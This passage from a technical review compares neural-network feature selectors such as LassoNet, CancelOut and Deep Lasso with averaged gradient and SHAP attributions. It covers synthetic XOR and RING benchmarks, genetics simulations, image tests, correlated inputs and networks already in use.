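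Some of these gaps depend on how the networks were trained. In the preprint *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (2023), gradients scored 53.8% on XOR and 25.8% on RING, while CancelOut scored 67.4% on XOR. The published version used a much weaker penalty on large weights, which may be why the gap between the two methods on XOR shrank from about 14 percentage points to three. LassoNet's figures stayed the same.

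Passemiers and colleagues also tested the methods on 11 datasets from earlier benchmarks, judging each method mainly by how well a random forest predicted from the features that method selected. Most differences were tiny, except on Madelon, where only 20 features matter. On a scale where 1 is perfect, LassoNet scored 0.950 there, CancelOut 0.697 and plain gradients 0.613. Random forests had the best average rank overall, although evaluating the selected features with a random forest may have favoured them.

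### A selector needs a network that has learned the task

With more than 32 features in total, the neural networks were close to guessing on RING. They had memorised the training examples instead of learning the rule. Passemiers and colleagues showed how easily this happens by training a network on decoys alone. With 64 decoys, the network could fit the labels of all 1,000 training examples, although every decoy was unrelated to the labels. A network that has memorised its data this way uses the decoys, so a faithful attribution method has to rank them highly.

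Selectors face the same problem, because a gate stays open only if the network makes good use of the input behind it. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and the label is their product, which is a version of XOR. Let the network predict $w z_1 z_2 x_1 x_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the gates and $w$ is how much of the rule the network has learned. The average squared error is

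$$(1 - w z_1 z_2)^2.$$

With both gates fully open, the slope that keeps the first gate open is $2w(1-w)$. This is 0.5 when $w = 0.5$, 0.18 when $w = 0.1$, and zero when the network has learned nothing. The penalty for open gates acts from the start, so it can close both gates before $w$ has grown. Once either gate is closed, the network can't learn the rule.

This example is too easy, because the network already contains the right product and training only has to raise $w$. With 2,048 features, there are about two million pairs to choose from.

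The preprint calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem" because choosing the right features requires a good model, and training a good model requires the right features. Up to 12 hours of automatic tuning per dataset didn't solve it. On both RING and XOR, the tuned networks had only about a 57% chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. LassoNet partly avoids the problem by using held-out data to decide how many features to keep. It avoided fitting the labels even when the researchers gave it 2,048 decoys and no relevant features.

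When the network does learn the task, selecting inputs during training and averaging attributions give similar results. In *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026) used an easier XOR problem with 50 binary features, on which an ordinary network was 99.9% accurate. Every method they tested found both relevant features every time. On a second dataset, with 3,000 examples and 30 relevant features out of 100, a selection layer trained with the network found all 30, and averaged attributions found 96% to 99% of them.

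But a model can rank features correctly without predicting well. With 2,048 features, random forests still ranked both RING features first, even though their predictions had become noticeably worse.

Removing features gradually may help a network that can't learn well from all of them at once. Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *ChaosMining*, trained a network, ranked the features by their attributions, dropped the lowest-ranked half and trained again. Reducing 369 features to three takes about seven rounds. On five synthetic formulas, this found more of the relevant features than the same procedure with simpler models, but it took much longer. It also combines the two routes, because the attributions determine which inputs the next network receives.

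### More features than examples

Genetics is a harder setting because a study may measure hundreds of thousands of variables in a few thousand people. In *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, Meng, Sun and colleagues simulated data with 26,000 gene activity levels or 350,000 genetic variants, of which 20, 100 or 500 affected the outcome. They compared five methods that explain a trained network, including LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP, with three selectors that work during training.

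Two of the three selectors, EAR-FS and GRACES, consistently did best across the simulations and real data. The third, CancelOut, did not, so selecting inputs during training was not enough by itself. Older methods such as the lasso remained competitive when few variables mattered and their effects were nearly linear. Meng and colleagues conclude that explanations of trained networks are more useful for auditing a model than for choosing its inputs. Computation also limited the comparison, because three of the five explanation methods were too slow for 350,000 variants and GRACES could rank only a limited number of them.

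The main measure in the simulations was recall, the share of the relevant variables that a method ranked near the top, often in the top 2%. For the genetic variants, the top 2% is a list of 7,000. If only 20 variants matter, even a list that contains all of them is 99.7% irrelevant, so high recall doesn't mean a biologist can trust any particular entry.

In *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the true positive rate, which is the share of relevant features that a method selects, and the false positive rate, which is the share of irrelevant features that it selects. A low false positive rate can still mean many mistakes. With five relevant and 995 irrelevant features, a rate of 1% means that the method selects about ten irrelevant features.

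Du and colleagues tested LassoNet and DFS, another training-time selector, on five formulas with five relevant features each. With 2,000 examples, LassoNet was almost perfect on the simplest formula as the total number of features rose from 200 to 1,000. On the other four, both selectors got worse as features were added, and did so rapidly once there were more features than examples. Du and colleagues used the default network designs and acknowledge that tuning might have helped. They didn't test saliency maps or SHAP, so their results don't show whether averaged attributions would have done better.

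Their own method avoids the chicken-and-egg problem by selecting features before it trains a network. In the simplest case, where the inputs are independent standard normal variables, it multiplies the label by the product of each pair of features and averages the result over the examples. If the label is $x_1x_2$, this average approaches 1 for the pair $x_1, x_2$ and 0 for every other pair, which identifies the two relevant features. The method generally performed better than LassoNet and DFS when there were few examples or many features. But it requires knowing or estimating the input distribution, and it can't detect a purely linear effect. If the label is just $x_1$, all of these averages approach 0.

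Some newer selectors directly limit wrong choices. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2026) describes one that approximately controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant. At a rate of 10%, a list of 20 features would contain about two mistakes on average. The rate does not measure how many relevant features the list leaves out, and the theory assumes a particular model of how the data arise.

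### Judging a selection by the accuracy it allows

Real datasets rarely come with a list of the relevant features. Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, therefore took 12 real datasets and added features of their own. These were random noise, noisy copies of existing features, or products of two existing features. Each method selected as many features as the original dataset had, and the researchers trained new networks on the selection. The table shows each method's average rank by accuracy among nine options, for a standard network when 75% of the features were additions (1 is best):

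| Method | Random noise | Noisy copies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |
| XGBoost (a set of decision trees) | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| LassoNet | 4.75 | 4.33 | 4.83 |
| No selection | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |

LassoNet, the best of the neural selectors on XOR, was mediocre here. It was consistently behind Deep Lasso, which Cherepanova and colleagues introduced. Deep Lasso adds a penalty to the training objective,

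$$\sum_j \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial X^{(j)}} \right\rVert_2,$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and $X^{(j)}$ is the whole column of values for feature $j$. Each term combines the gradients for one feature over all examples into a single number. After training, these same numbers rank the features. Deep Lasso is thus a kind of aggregated gradient attribution, computed for a network that has learned to keep most of those gradients small.

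The benchmark doesn't include averaged gradients or SHAP values from an ordinary network, so it can't show how much the penalty improves on plain averaging. Accuracy also isn't enough to determine which features are right. A product of two useful features contains real information, so a selector that picks it instead of the originals hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The methods' rankings agreed least when the added features were products and most when they were pure noise.

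### The missing comparison on images

Apparently nobody has compared averaged saliency maps with a shared training-time mask on images where the relevant pixels are known. XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues' benchmark with T-shaped and L-shaped figures, tests only explanations of trained models. So does the image part of ChaosMining, which scores each map separately instead of averaging them.

ChaosMining does support the point about learning the task. Shi and colleagues pasted a small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels into a background of 224 by 224, and trained networks to classify the small photograph. They then drew the smallest rectangle around the 1,024 pixels with the highest attributions and measured its overlap with the true location. With a background of random noise and a random location, ResNet-50 was 82.1% accurate and its gradient maps had an overlap of 0.68. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16,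 was 24.5% accurate and had an overlap of 0.05. VGG-13 never got beyond guessing, and its overlap was 0.02, about what a rectangle around the whole image would score. (The rectangle makes this a harsh test, because one stray pixel in a corner can stretch it across the picture.)

Half of these datasets would suit a comparison of both routes, because the small photograph is always in the centre. A shared mask would have to keep the photograph's 1,024 pixels out of 50,176, and an average map would have to highlight them. The 2,500 simulated brain images in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025), where 53 of 5,290 positions contain the information, would also be suitable. Until someone runs such a test, the results on tabular data are only indirect evidence about images, because neighbouring inputs in an image are far more alike than the independent decoys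 in XOR and RING.

### Choosing between near-identical inputs

A selector that is penalized for each input it uses keeps only one of two exact copies, and the one it keeps can change between training runs. Near copies cause the same problem when data are scarce. Suppose the label is $x_1$ plus noise, each with a variance of 1, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.99 with $x_1$. Predicting from $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ raises the expected squared error by only 2%. $x_2$ will give the lower error in about 24% of datasets with 100 examples and about 1% of datasets with 1,000.

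Something similar may have happened when Du and colleagues looked for genetic variants related to cognitive test scores in 755 people. LassoNet and DFS each selected 24 of 377 variants but shared only three, while two random selections would share about 1.5 on average. Both methods selected a variant in the gene *NRAP*, but not the same one. Nearby variants are often inherited together, so the methods may have found the same signal through different inputs, which a scientist would miss by comparing only the lists of variants.

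Suwa and colleagues measured how much selections changed when they left out different parts of a collection of 5,172 emails, each described by the frequencies of 3,000 words. For every method, two lists of the top 100 words shared only about 55 to 65 words. The full rankings were less stable for the selection layer trained with the network (average correlation 0.16) than for the attribution methods (0.55 to 0.74). Much of a full ranking covers words that hardly matter, so the overlap of the top 100 is probably more useful, and it was similar for both approaches. The experiment doesn't show how much of the instability came from correlated words.

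Averaged attributions are steadier than selection in one respect, because recomputing them for a fixed network gives the same answer apart from sampling error. They divide the credit between two copies of an input according to how that network uses them. Retraining can change the division, as it changed the saliency maps of the 30 ResNet-18 networks. Users of either method can retrain several times and record how often each input is selected or ranks highest. But if a selector alternates between two exact copies, it will select each in only half of the runs, unless the two share a gate.

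### Explaining a network already in use

Selection during training describes the network it produces, which may use different inputs from an existing model. Suppose a factory already uses a model $f = 0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are readings from two sensors that normally agree. An engineer trains a new network with gates on the same data, and it keeps only $x_1$. This is correct for the new network, which works just as well with one sensor. But if the second sensor fails and reads 0 instead of 4, the output of the factory's model drops by 1.6. Mean absolute SHAP for the existing model would have divided the importance 60 to 40, showing that the second sensor matters.

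Suwa and colleagues tried adding a selection layer to a network that had already been trained. They froze the network's weights, gave each input a multiplier that started at 1, and trained only the multipliers, with a penalty on their size. Because the later layers can't change, they can't compensate for a small multiplier as they could during ordinary training. On the dataset with 30 relevant features, this layer found 90.6% of them, fewer than averaged attributions did. On TabPFN, a transformer pretrained for small tables, it found 29 of the 30, the same number as SHAP.

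Even when the network is frozen, the multipliers can misrepresent which inputs it uses. In the factory's model, the layer would turn the output into $0.6w_1x_1 + 0.4w_2x_2$. Since the sensors agree, raising $w_1$ keeps the predictions accurate and adds less to the penalty than raising $w_2$ would. With a small penalty, the best solution is close to $w_1 = 1.67$ and $w_2 = 0$. A multiplier of zero would therefore mean only that rescaling the first input can make up for losing the second, even though the factory's model uses both.
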